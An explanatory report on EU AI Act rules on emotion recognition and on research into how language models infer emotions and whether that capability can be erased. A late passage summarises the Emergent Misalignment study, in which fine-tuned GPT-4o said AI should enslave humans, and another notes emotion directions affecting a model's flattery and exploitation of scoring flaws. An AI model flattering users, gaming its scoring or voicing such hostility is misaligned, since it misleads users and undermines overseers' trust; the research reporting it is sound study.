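Whether a general-purpose assistant falls under the high-risk rules depends on its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. This applies especially where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes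 it.

A capability can therefore have legal consequences even though the Act does not prohibit it. The provider can avoid these consequences by describing clear limits in all its documents, without changing the model. The draft, which the Commission published for comment in May 2026, concerns only high-risk classification. It does not suggest that failing to exclude emotion recognition breaches Article 5.

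Software that infers mood only from text is outside the emotion recognition category, but it can still be high-risk. Annex III separately lists systems intended for recruitment and for managing relationships at work, whatever data they analyse. The European Commission says in the draft that involving a person in the decision does not remove a system from these categories, although it can help a provider show that the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task.

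### The employer's request under EU law

The manager's question about the video breaches Article 5(1)(f). The company is the deployer, the recording contains a face and a voice, and the European Commission interprets "workplace" as including recruitment. The manager has no medical or safety reason for asking. The provider never advertised emotion recognition, but that makes no difference. The manager could legally ask for a summary of the candidate's answers, or even a count of the candidate's smiles, as long as nobody uses the count to infer a mood.

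The provider has probably not breached the ban by selling the assistant, but it has done less than the Commission expects, because its instructions do not mention emotions or tell customers that this use is illegal. The provider would also find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen workplace use, since it sells the assistant to companies. If it runs the assistant on its own servers, a request that mentions a job interview also reveals the workplace setting. An authority could reasonably argue that training the assistant to decline such requests is a feasible and proportionate safeguard under paragraph 40, though paragraph 41 does not clearly require it. Once the provider learns what the manager is doing, it has to act, perhaps by warning the company or suspending its account.

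The chat messages are plain text with no record of how anyone typed, so under the Commission's interpretation neither the company nor the provider breaches Article 5. If the Court of Justice rejected that interpretation, the company would be in the same position as with the video.

Other laws still protect the staff. The messages are personal data, so the GDPR governs what the company may do with them. It also restricts decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. Horiuchi notes that, under guidance endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, an employer cannot avoid this restriction by having a person approve the result without properly considering it. National employment law may add limits.

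From December 2027, the high-risk rules could also apply to the analysis of the messages. The provider sells the assistant for "analysis" and excludes nothing, so under the draft guidelines the assistant's intended purpose might include evaluating staff. If the provider excluded that use and the company still made the assistant a permanent tool for monitoring staff, the company would have changed the intended purpose and so could take on a provider's duties. It is unclear whether one question from one manager would have the same effect. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility shifts between companies.

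### Enforcement since August 2026

National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone may make. According to the European Commission, the rules for enforcing the bans only began to apply on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, member states were still designating their authorities. The lack of action in the bans' first year is therefore little evidence of whether companies were complying. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same maximum for the newest bans in Article 5.

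The Commission gained its own enforcement powers on the same day in August. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers concern the Act's rules for models, but the bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation apply to systems.

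The press appears not to have reported any decision under Article 5(1)(f) or (g) between August and early December 2026. Some decisions may still exist, because national authorities can act without attracting much attention. A case like the manager's would also be hard to discover. The candidate would probably never learn of the request, and the main evidence would be in the assistant's logs, which an authority would have to obtain from the company or the provider.

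## How capabilities arise from predicting the next token

The provider in the manager's case never intended to teach its assistant about emotions. The assistant can still answer the manager's question, mostly because pretraining rewards a network for detecting anything about a writer that affects the next word.

### Why predicting text rewards inferring a mood

Suppose a training text is a customer's email to a shop containing the words "your driver finally arrived this morning, and I". The next word may well be "complained" if the customer is angry, but "thanked" is more likely if the customer is relieved. The customer mentioned "three weeks of excuses" earlier in the email, which suggests anger.

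Say that angry customers continue with "complained" 30% of the time and relieved customers 1% of the time. A network that ignores the earlier sentence, and so in effect treats the two moods as equally likely, should give "complained" a probability of

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.155

A network that uses the earlier sentence to put the chance of anger at 90% should give it

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.271

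If the next word really is "complained", the loss at that position is −ln 0.155, or about 1.86, for the network that ignores the clue and −ln 0.271, or about 1.31, for the network that uses it. Some customers who sound angry will turn out to be relieved, and then the clue makes the prediction worse. But over many emails, good estimates of mood lower the average loss, so training favours them even though nobody has labelled a single email with its writer's mood. The general form of the sum is

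p(next token | text) = Σ p(mood | text) × p(next token | mood, text)

where the sum runs over all the moods the writer might be in.

Age and intentions, like mood, help predict the next words. A writer who mentions a school exam next week is more likely to write next about "my mum" than "my grandchildren". A character in a novel who has just hidden a letter will probably lie when someone asks about it.

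Ordinary text also contains something close to labels. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 34,000 Reddit posts in which people describe an experience and name their own emotion, in phrases such as "I feel" followed by an emotion word. When a network learns to predict "ashamed" after an account of a failed exam, it learns from the post much as it would from an example labelled by hand.

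The sums above describe what an ideal predictor would do. A real network might do almost as well by associating "excuses" with "complained", without forming anything as general as an estimate of mood. Only experiments can determine which of these a network does.

### The sentiment neuron

In an early OpenAI study, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, roughly one character. The network was of an older type than today's language models and had 4,096 units, each holding a number that changed as the network processed a review.

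The researchers then used small sets of labelled reviews to find out what the units represented. One unit tracked whether a review was favourable. A simple threshold on that unit correctly classified 92.30% of film reviews from the website IMDB, and using all 4,096 units raised the figure only to 92.88%. A strong earlier system trained on labelled reviews for this task reached 91.87%, although the best system of the time reached 94.09%.

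Holding the unit at a positive value made the network generate praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and holding it at a negative value produced mostly complaints. The network was therefore using the unit to make predictions.

Radford and colleagues needed labels only to find the capability, which was already in the network. The small number of labels they needed shows this. With a dozen labelled examples from another set of film reviews, their model matched some earlier systems, and with a few hundred it outperformed all of them.

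The experiment was a favourable case, because few things predict the wording of a product review better than whether the customer liked the product. The network did much worse on a task built from descriptions of pictures, which are very different from reviews. An opinion of a hammock is also simpler than a person's emotional state. The experiment does not show whether today's much larger models keep such a capability in one place.

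### The dispute over sudden jumps

Capabilities can appear abruptly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks at which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The 2022 list also includes recognizing toxic comments, which is closer to judging moods. That ability appeared in one family of models at about 7 billion parameters.

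Wei and colleagues also describe a test in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3 failed it even at full size, and its developers suspected that the network's design caused the failure. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general design, later passed. A capability that today's largest model lacks may therefore appear in a larger model without a new design.

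*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger models come from the way researchers score answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer of k tokens counts only if every token is right, the model's score is about pᵏ. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises the score from about 0.03 to about 0.59.

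| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 |

Accuracy per digit rises by the same amount from each row to the next, so the number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the score for complete answers rises by 5 percentage points in the first step and by 41 in the last. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model that gets 3% of complete answers right will score zero on 20 questions more often than not and appear to lack the ability. The formula assumes that errors on different digits are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false, but real results followed the same pattern. When they gave GPT-3 models of several sizes partial credit for arithmetic, the jump became a smooth rise,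 and when they added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

This arithmetic doesn't matter for an answer as short as "angry", but multiple-choice tests also have a threshold. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.45 to 0.55 goes from no marks to full marks. More than 92% of the sudden abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probabilities the models gave to the options.

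According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives took up the reply, writing that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked the 2022 paper. That claim goes too far, because Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise gradual improvement, and had found that the loss on six of their tasks improved while accuracy stayed near chance. CSET adds that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, since a model that almost manages a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it. The smoother measures also came after the jumps, so they did not show that anyone could have predicted the jumps.

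### Where the dispute stands

Recent experiments on sudden jumps in capability have examined the role of chance rather than scoring. Training starts from random parameter values, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on addition with hundreds of different seeds and tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A developer who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden jump whenever a model succeeded after the next smaller one had failed.

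Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, so the scoring had not created the split. They then reset part of a language model with half a billion parameters to random values, retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, and found the same split. When questions made up 5% of the text, almost every copy failed even to answer in the right format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all performed at around chance or better. A model three times the size consistently reached that level at 10%.

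Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked single capabilities through ordinary next-token training. They used Pythia, a set of research models saved at intervals throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times. In the training run the paper plots, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

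The leap coincided with a change in *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the network uses for a prediction. When the researchers put the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the leap, that copy could largely do the task too. So at least some jumps in these small models reflect a real change inside the network.

A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps, and that nobody yet knows a general way to tell which jumps reflect a change in the model's internal workings. Researchers have made limited progress in forecasting when capabilities will appear. In one method the survey describes, they train small models further on a task, which makes the capability appear at smaller model sizes. They can then use the size of that shift to predict whether the capability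 will have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

### Why separate training matters more to the law

Krakauer and colleagues think that whether a capability appeared suddenly or without explicit training has little to do with emergence as complexity scientists understand it, which requires evidence that the network has formed simpler internal descriptions of its material. A legislator can leave that question open and ask whether the capability came from a separate training step that the provider could have skipped. If it came from predicting ordinary text, there was no such step, whether the capability appeared suddenly or improved a little with every model.

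Emotion inference seems to have improved gradually. Shu and colleagues removed the emotion words from Reddit posts and asked models to supply them. Google's Gemma 2 models found the author's exact word 8% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 22% with 9 billion and 27% with 27 billion. Three sizes are too few to rule out a jump between them, but these figures give no sign that the capability surprised anyone. A law that covered only capabilities that emerge abruptly would probably not apply to emotion inference.

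Capabilities that appear abruptly are harder for a provider to foresee. If a capability can appear suddenly as models grow, tests on a small model offer little assurance about a larger one, and the experiments with seeds suggest that even two models trained the same way can differ. The European Commission expects providers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a provider might plausibly argue that a capability without precedent was not foreseeable. That argument would be hard to make about judging sentiment, because researchers have known since 2017 that this capability can arise from text prediction.

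Whether a model had separate training also has to be established for each model, and an outsider usually cannot tell whether the developer used examples with labelled emotions in post-training. Leaving such examples out might weaken the capability without eliminating it. In the Reddit test, RoBERTa, a 2019 model with only 125 million parameters, found the author's exact word 32% of the time. It had been trained only to fill in missing words in ordinary text, a task closely related to next-token prediction.

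### Learning a skill from its parts

A developer might hope to avoid unwanted capabilities by training a model only on its intended tasks. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether a network can always learn a narrow skill when trained on that skill alone.

The networks received strings of ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether a particular group of four digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The composite task was to do the same for all 16 digits together. A network that can do the simple tasks only needs to combine their four answers. For example, if three groups have an odd number of ones and one has an even number, the total is odd. Without the simple tasks, the network has to find all at once which 16 of the 64 digits matter.

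Of 40 networks trained on both the simple tasks and the composite one, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. Of 40 networks trained only on the composite task, none did. With one layer fewer, only 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and they took much longer. This is consistent with one layer computing the simple answers and the next combining them.

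Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and do not know how strong the effect is for real skills. They note that developers can train many specialised systems on narrow data, and that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a broad collection of text. The networks that learned the composite task also had examples of it in their data. The experiment therefore shows that permitted skills can make a forbidden one far easier to learn, but not that the forbidden skill will arise from the permitted ones alone.

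That is still a problem for a ban if reading emotions is a composite skill of this kind. Judging that a colleague's message is resentful may draw on grammar, knowledge of what was promised to whom, and a sense of what people usually find unfair. A general-purpose model needs all of these for lawful work, and ordinary text also contains many examples of the composite skill itself.

### What models can infer without a dedicated module

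General-purpose models rate the emotional tone of words and pictures much as people do. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave five language models words and photographs that large groups of people had already rated. They asked, for instance, how strongly a word expressed happiness on a scale from 1 to 5, and ran each model 20 times. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the correlation with the average human rating of words was between 0.89 and 0.93 for each basic emotion, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On one set of photographs, it was 0.89 for how pleasant the picture was and 0.81 for how arousing it was. The model's ratings also varied less across its 20 runs than the human ratings did across people, so it reproduced the average opinion better than the range of opinions.

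The Reddit test is harder because the model has to work out what one particular person felt. Shu and colleagues tried 14 models on posts that contained 251 different emotion words. Without examples, GPT-4o gave the author's exact word 31% of the time. In 39% of cases, its word at least matched the author's on each of eight basic emotions and on whether the feeling was positive or negative, which a random guess would do about once in a thousand times. Four examples from similar posts raised the two figures to 36% and 44%. Telling the models to reason step by step made most of them worse.

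Many of the errors were near misses, such as "angry" for "furious" or "grateful" for "thankful". The researchers also took 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the post's author clearly disagreed and asked three experts on emotion which word fitted better, without revealing where each word came from. A majority of the experts preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the author's in 89, and the experts often disagreed with one another. A score of 100% is probably impossible from the posts alone.

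Both studies used models much weaker than today's best. Current models may score higher, although no model can detect a feeling that leaves no trace in the text.

Evidence on personal attributes is weaker. In the Facebook study that Horiuchi cites, the models' estimates were only modestly accurate for every personality trait, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.33. The study used archived posts and did not test what a model could learn about someone in a live conversation. Personality may also be harder to infer than age or occupation, because hardly any single remark reveals how conscientious someone is, while one remark can reveal a person's age or occupation, like the one about the school exam in the earlier example.

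None of these scores measures how well a general-purpose model reads a face or a voice. The same reasoning applies to models that accept pictures, since recognising a delighted expression helps a network predict the caption "the delighted winner". But a caption records what its writer thought the person felt, which may be wrong.

### Agreeing with observers and knowing what someone feels

Most tests of emotion recognition compare a model's answers with labels from observers, so a high score means the model labels emotions as other people would. If five listeners think a speaker sounds angry and the model also answers "angry", the answer is marked correct even if the speaker was frightened.

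Observers' judgments of emotion can differ greatly from what people say they feel. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared the predictions of models trained on observers' labels with speakers' reports of their own emotions, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 means none. Agreement was about 0 for activation (how calm or agitated a person feels) and about 0.3 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is). Agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people talked about something that mattered to them personally. The models might therefore predict valence fairly well in a job interview, since the candidate presumably cares about the outcome. But that is an extrapolation, and candidates also have reasons to hide what they feel.

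Written accounts show a smaller gap. *CAREBench* (2026) contains 1,000 short personal stories whose writers labelled their own emotions. Five outside readers also labelled each story in a subset of 500. The readers largely agreed with the writers about which emotions were common, but they named fewer emotions and rated negative ones as slightly less intense. A model trained on readers' labels would therefore probably learn to understate distress.

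Faces are the most doubtful source of information about emotion. The campaigners against emotion recognition relied on a review that found no reliable link between expressions and inner states. Horiuchi more cautiously says that facial movements sometimes vary with emotion, but that the evidence does not support reading a particular emotion from a particular expression regardless of context. People scowl when they concentrate, and some smile when they are embarrassed. If the face does not contain the information, more training data would not help, although the person's words and situation might supply some of it.

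If the manager asks about the video, the assistant might therefore call the candidate nervous, and most viewers might agree, but all of them might be wrong. This complicates any legal test of whether a model can infer emotions. The models that El-Tawil and colleagues tested would count as lacking the capability if the test relied on speakers' own reports of how agitated they felt, and a developer would have nothing to remove. The same models could count as having it if the test relied on observers' labels, which are what an employer would receive.

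## Whether a capability sits in a separable part of the network

To remove emotion inference from its assistant, a provider would first look for the part of the network responsible for it. The sentiment neuron reported in 2017 suggests such a part could exist, but the network containing that neuron had learned only to predict product reviews.

A part of the network is separable if, without it, the prohibited capability fails and the permitted capabilities still work. Researchers test this by *ablation*, which means switching off part of a network and measuring what the model can still do. Almost any damage makes a network a little worse, so they also switch off randomly chosen parts for comparison.

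Many experiments test only the first condition. Removing the battery from a pocket calculator stops it from adding, even though the battery doesn't do the addition.

### Neurons, directions and circuits

For each token, a language model computes a list of numbers called an *activation vector*. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the vector has 896 numbers. The layers contain *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and *neurons*, which each compute one number from the vector and change the vector in proportion to that number. A *circuit* is a set of heads and neurons that together account for most of the model's performance on some task.

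An activation vector is a point in a space with 896 dimensions. A *direction* is a particular mixture of the 896 numbers. To find a direction for anger, researchers might average the vectors of many angry texts and subtract the average for calm ones. A new text's anger score is how far its vector lies along that direction. Every neuron might contribute a little to this direction, so a search for a single anger neuron could fail even though an anger direction exists.

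A network probably has to represent far more than 896 properties of a text. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, which Michaud and colleagues discuss, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. A network that needed three could place them 120 degrees apart, but erasing one would then remove a quarter of the squared length of each of the others, since cos² 120° = 0.25. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions almost at right angles to each other, so the overlaps can be small, but some remain. Superposition would also explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text.

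### Erasing a direction

The simplest way to erase a direction w from an activation vector x is to subtract the part of x that lies along w:

x′ = x − w(w·x)/‖w‖²

Here w·x is the sum of the products of matching numbers in w and x, and ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, the direction for mood is w = (3, 4), and a text has the vector x = (2, 1). Then w·x = 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 and ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, so

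x′ = (2, 1) − (10/25) × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new mood score, w·x′, is 0. A second text with the vector (5, 5) differs from the first only along w, so the same calculation also moves it to (0.8, −0.6). The network can no longer distinguish the two texts using this vector alone.

But suppose the first of the two numbers measures how formal a text is. The erasure changed the texts' formality scores from 2 and 5 to 0.8 for both, which removed a difference the developer wanted to keep. If w had been (0, 1), at right angles to formality, the erasure would have left both scores unchanged. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes the same problem in a related method for erasing objects and artistic styles, which damages other concepts that correlate with the target or are not at right angles to it.

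*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method, least-squares concept erasure, that changes the vectors as little as possible while guaranteeing that no linear classifier can detect the concept. A linear classifier adds up the numbers in a vector with fixed weights. The method first rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the directions that correlate with the concept and reverses the rescaling:

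r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average vector, W does the rescaling, W⁺ reverses it, and P picks out the directions to remove. If the vectors already average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction, this amounts to erasing a single direction, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves for concepts that are either present or absent.

The guarantee holds because the erasure gives angry and calm texts the same average vector. With the usual loss functions, a linear classifier's average loss on either group cannot be lower than its loss on that group's average vector. The classifier gives the same answer for both averages because they are identical, so it can do no better than a classifier that ignores the text.

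However, information can survive in a non-linear form. Suppose that angry texts have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and calm texts have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the method leaves them unchanged. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every angry text and −1 for every calm one. A straight line can also put three of the four points on the correct side, which the method's guarantee allows because it covers average loss, not the number of correct answers. Language models contain non-linear steps, so a later layer could use the remaining information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erased vectors with non-linear classifiers. The LEACE paper conjectures that nobody can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

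The side effects of erasing a concept depend on how much else relies on it. The LEACE researchers erased gender from vectors that represented short biographies, and a classifier's accuracy at naming the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B. The model's average loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Erasing emotion would probably do more damage than erasing gender from biographies and less than erasing parts of speech, but these experiments don't show how much.

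### How much sentiment depends on one direction

Researchers can easily find a direction for sentiment in many language models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found one in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. They also selected film reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, then erased a sentiment direction at every layer while the model classified them. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Erasing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, which suggests that the model stores the sentiment of a clause at the comma as well as at the emotional words.

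The sentiment direction carried only part of the information the model used. In GPT-2, Tigges and colleagues traced a simple version of the task to a circuit of nine attention heads. They then replaced the circuit's input from the emotional words with the values from a review of the opposite sentiment. This reversed the model's answer 97% of the time, but replacing only the part of the input along the sentiment direction reversed it 58% of the time.

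Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, averaged the vectors of about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. This method used no positive or negative labels. Erasing that direction at every layer reduced one model to guessing but barely affected another.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) erased more of the vector, but at only one layer. They found directions for eight emotions, which together span seven dimensions, and removed all seven.

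| Experiment | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss from random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues, film reviews | Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 62% | under 1 point |
| Radwan, film reviews | Llama-3-8B | 88.0% | 82.5% | 0.2 points |
| Radwan, film reviews | Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 0.9 points |
| Radwan, film reviews | Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 0.1 points |
| Khan and colleagues, tweets | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 87.2% | 77.8% | 0.8 points |
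| Khan and colleagues, tweets | Qwen2.5-3B | 87.5% | 77.8% | 0.5 points |

These models clearly use the erased directions, since erasing random ones has so little effect. But most of them still classify texts far more accurately than chance. Khan and colleagues' models may have recomputed the sentiment in later layers, or used information outside the seven dimensions.

The comparison with random directions also exaggerates how much the emotion directions differ from random ones. In the smaller Qwen2.5 model, removing the seven emotion dimensions changed the vectors about six times as much as removing seven random ones, measured by squared length, and in the larger model about 23 times as much. Khan and colleagues repeated the test, removing only enough of the emotion component to match the size of the random change. Removing the emotion component then lowered scores by 2.4 and 1.1 points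 more than the random removal did. On film reviews the difference was about 0.6 points, too small to rule out chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Weaker removal should do less damage, so this doesn't show that the original losses were an artefact, but a fair comparison gives a much smaller effect than the one in the table.

### Emotions in text, voices and faces

Sentiment only distinguishes good from bad, whereas an employer might want to know whether someone is angry or afraid. Researchers can also recover specific emotions from a model's activation vectors, but a classifier that does this might be detecting vocabulary that the model doesn't use to judge emotions. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) sorted stories into 12 emotions using only an average of fixed vectors for the words in each story, with no language model to interpret them. The method was right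 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, even though the instructions for the stories forbade naming the emotion.

Experiments that change the activations are more informative. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) gave ten models short accounts of events, whose writers had named the emotion they felt. They used only accounts for which the model named the same emotion as the writer. While the model processed one account, they replaced some of its activations with those from an account of a different emotion, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Replacing the output of the attention heads had this effect mainly in a few middle layers, such as layers 9 to 11 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. The same parts were not critical for a similarly worded task unrelated to emotion.

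That control tests the second condition for separability on only one task, while a general-purpose assistant performs thousands. Tak and colleagues also found directions for *appraisals*, the judgments about an event that, according to one psychological theory, give rise to emotions. Strengthening the direction for "someone else is responsible" made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it produced more answers of "guilt". An assistant has to identify who was responsible for a late delivery to summarise a complaint about it, so a developer would have to erase the emotion without erasing the appraisal. This may be easier in some layers than in others, because the directions for emotions and appraisals overlapped most in the early layers and were almost at right angles by the last one.

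Models that process speech also have partly specialised neurons. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) found that, in three such models, switching off the neurons for one emotion mostly damaged recognition of that emotion and largely spared recognition of the others. The neurons for anger therefore differ from those for sadness, but both sets might also be used for tasks other than recognising emotions.

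Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, derived directions for six emotions in three models that accept images. Adding one of these directions to the activations of Qwen3-VL changed the emotion the model identified in an average of 47% of photographs of faces, but the gender it identified in only 2%. Removing all six directions damaged emotion recognition much more than removing random directions. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that earlier attention heads specialise in particular groups of emotions, but later heads are used for all of them.

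Xing and colleagues also derived emotion directions from written stories, and these changed how the models interpreted faces about as strongly as the directions derived from faces did. The EU ban covers inferring emotions from faces but, as the Commission interprets it, not from text. If both kinds of inference depended on the same direction, a developer could not remove the prohibited one and keep the permitted one. But the cosine of the angle between a text direction and the matching face direction was only 0.15 to 0.31, so erasing one would remove just 2–10% of the squared length of the other. A developer might be able to erase the face directions and leave most of the text directions intact, but would have to test whether the model could still infer emotions from faces with what was left.

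### Another person's emotion and the model's own

These experiments concern how a model represents another person's emotion, which is what the employer wants to know. Others concern emotion in the model's own behaviour, such as an angry tone in its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes *affect*, a first-person feeling, from *empathy*, a response to another person's feeling. A model could have directions for both without feeling anything.

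In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.2-3B to reply in one of six emotions and identified the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to expressing it. Switching off two to four of these neurons in each layer sharply weakened the emotion in the model's activations. The circuits for different emotions overlapped by about 6% on average in their neurons and by 45% in their attention heads. When the researchers stimulated a circuit without telling the model to express any emotion, the model's replies had the intended tone 99.65% of the time.

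Expression may therefore be fairly easy to control, but a provider that removed it would not comply with a ban on emotion recognition, because an assistant that could no longer sound angry might still recognise an angry employee. Wang and colleagues also found that a failed intervention does not prove a capability is absent. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction for a negative emotion produced the intended tone less than 5% of the time, although the model usually expressed the same emotions when told to.

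Emotion directions can also affect behaviour that has no obvious connection to emotion. Khan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew and others, who found that such directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced the model's preferences, its tendency to flatter users, and how often it exploited flaws in how its tasks were scored. Erasing these directions to comply with a ban might make a model more or less reliable in these respects.

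### Entangled skills

Pruning, which permanently deletes parts of a network, gives the clearest evidence that capabilities don't separate neatly. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of odd-or-even tasks, similar to those in their experiment on learning a skill from its parts. They then tried to remove one family's composite task while keeping the other's. They measured how much deleting each neuron affected the task they wanted to keep, and deleted the least important neurons first.

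In one experiment, researchers took networks that had learned a wanted and an unwanted task, and deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping the wanted task recoverable with a little retraining. Often they could also partly restore the unwanted task, with far less training than learning it from scratch would take. How entangled the two tasks were depended heavily on the random seed, so pruning could remove one for good in some networks but not in others trained in the same way on the same kind of data. An inspector who found a clean separation in one model therefore could not assume that the next version would have it too.

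Further training separated the tasks. Michaud and colleagues continued to train the networks on the wanted task and added a *group-sparsity* penalty to the loss:

total loss = L(θ) + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains all the parameters of one neuron, the square root is the length of the vector they form, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a neuron contributes little, the penalty pushes all its parameters towards zero together, so the wanted task becomes concentrated in fewer neurons while the unwanted task fades. After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted task, and they could no longer restore the unwanted one at any level of pruning.

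Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a real language model, to specialise it in Python code. After a moderate amount of retraining, models with randomly chosen parts removed did about as well as models without the parts estimated to matter least for Python. This suggests that the model had no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that the estimate could identify. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might do better. They did not test the pruned models outside Python, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the model's other knowledge survived.

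Narrow training can also have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the code contained security flaws that the answer did not mention. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear in a model trained on examples where the user asked for flawed code for a security class. The model trained on unmentioned flaws had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant to be, as well as how to write bad code.

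The change was mainly in the model's tendencies. It could presumably have written hostile answers before, given a suitable prompt. But a developer who trains an assistant to give wrong or evasive answers about people's feelings should also check whether it has become less honest about other things.

### What a developer can do with a location

Finding a representation gives the developer something specific to change. If ablating it damages emotion recognition much more than a random change of the same size, the model was using it. But the model may have other ways to reach the same answer. Tigges and colleagues suspect that they missed some of the circuitry, partly because networks sometimes compensate when researchers disable a component. If a provider erased a sentiment direction and accuracy fell only from 87% to 78%, the model would still have enough of the capability that a job candidate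 would not be protected.

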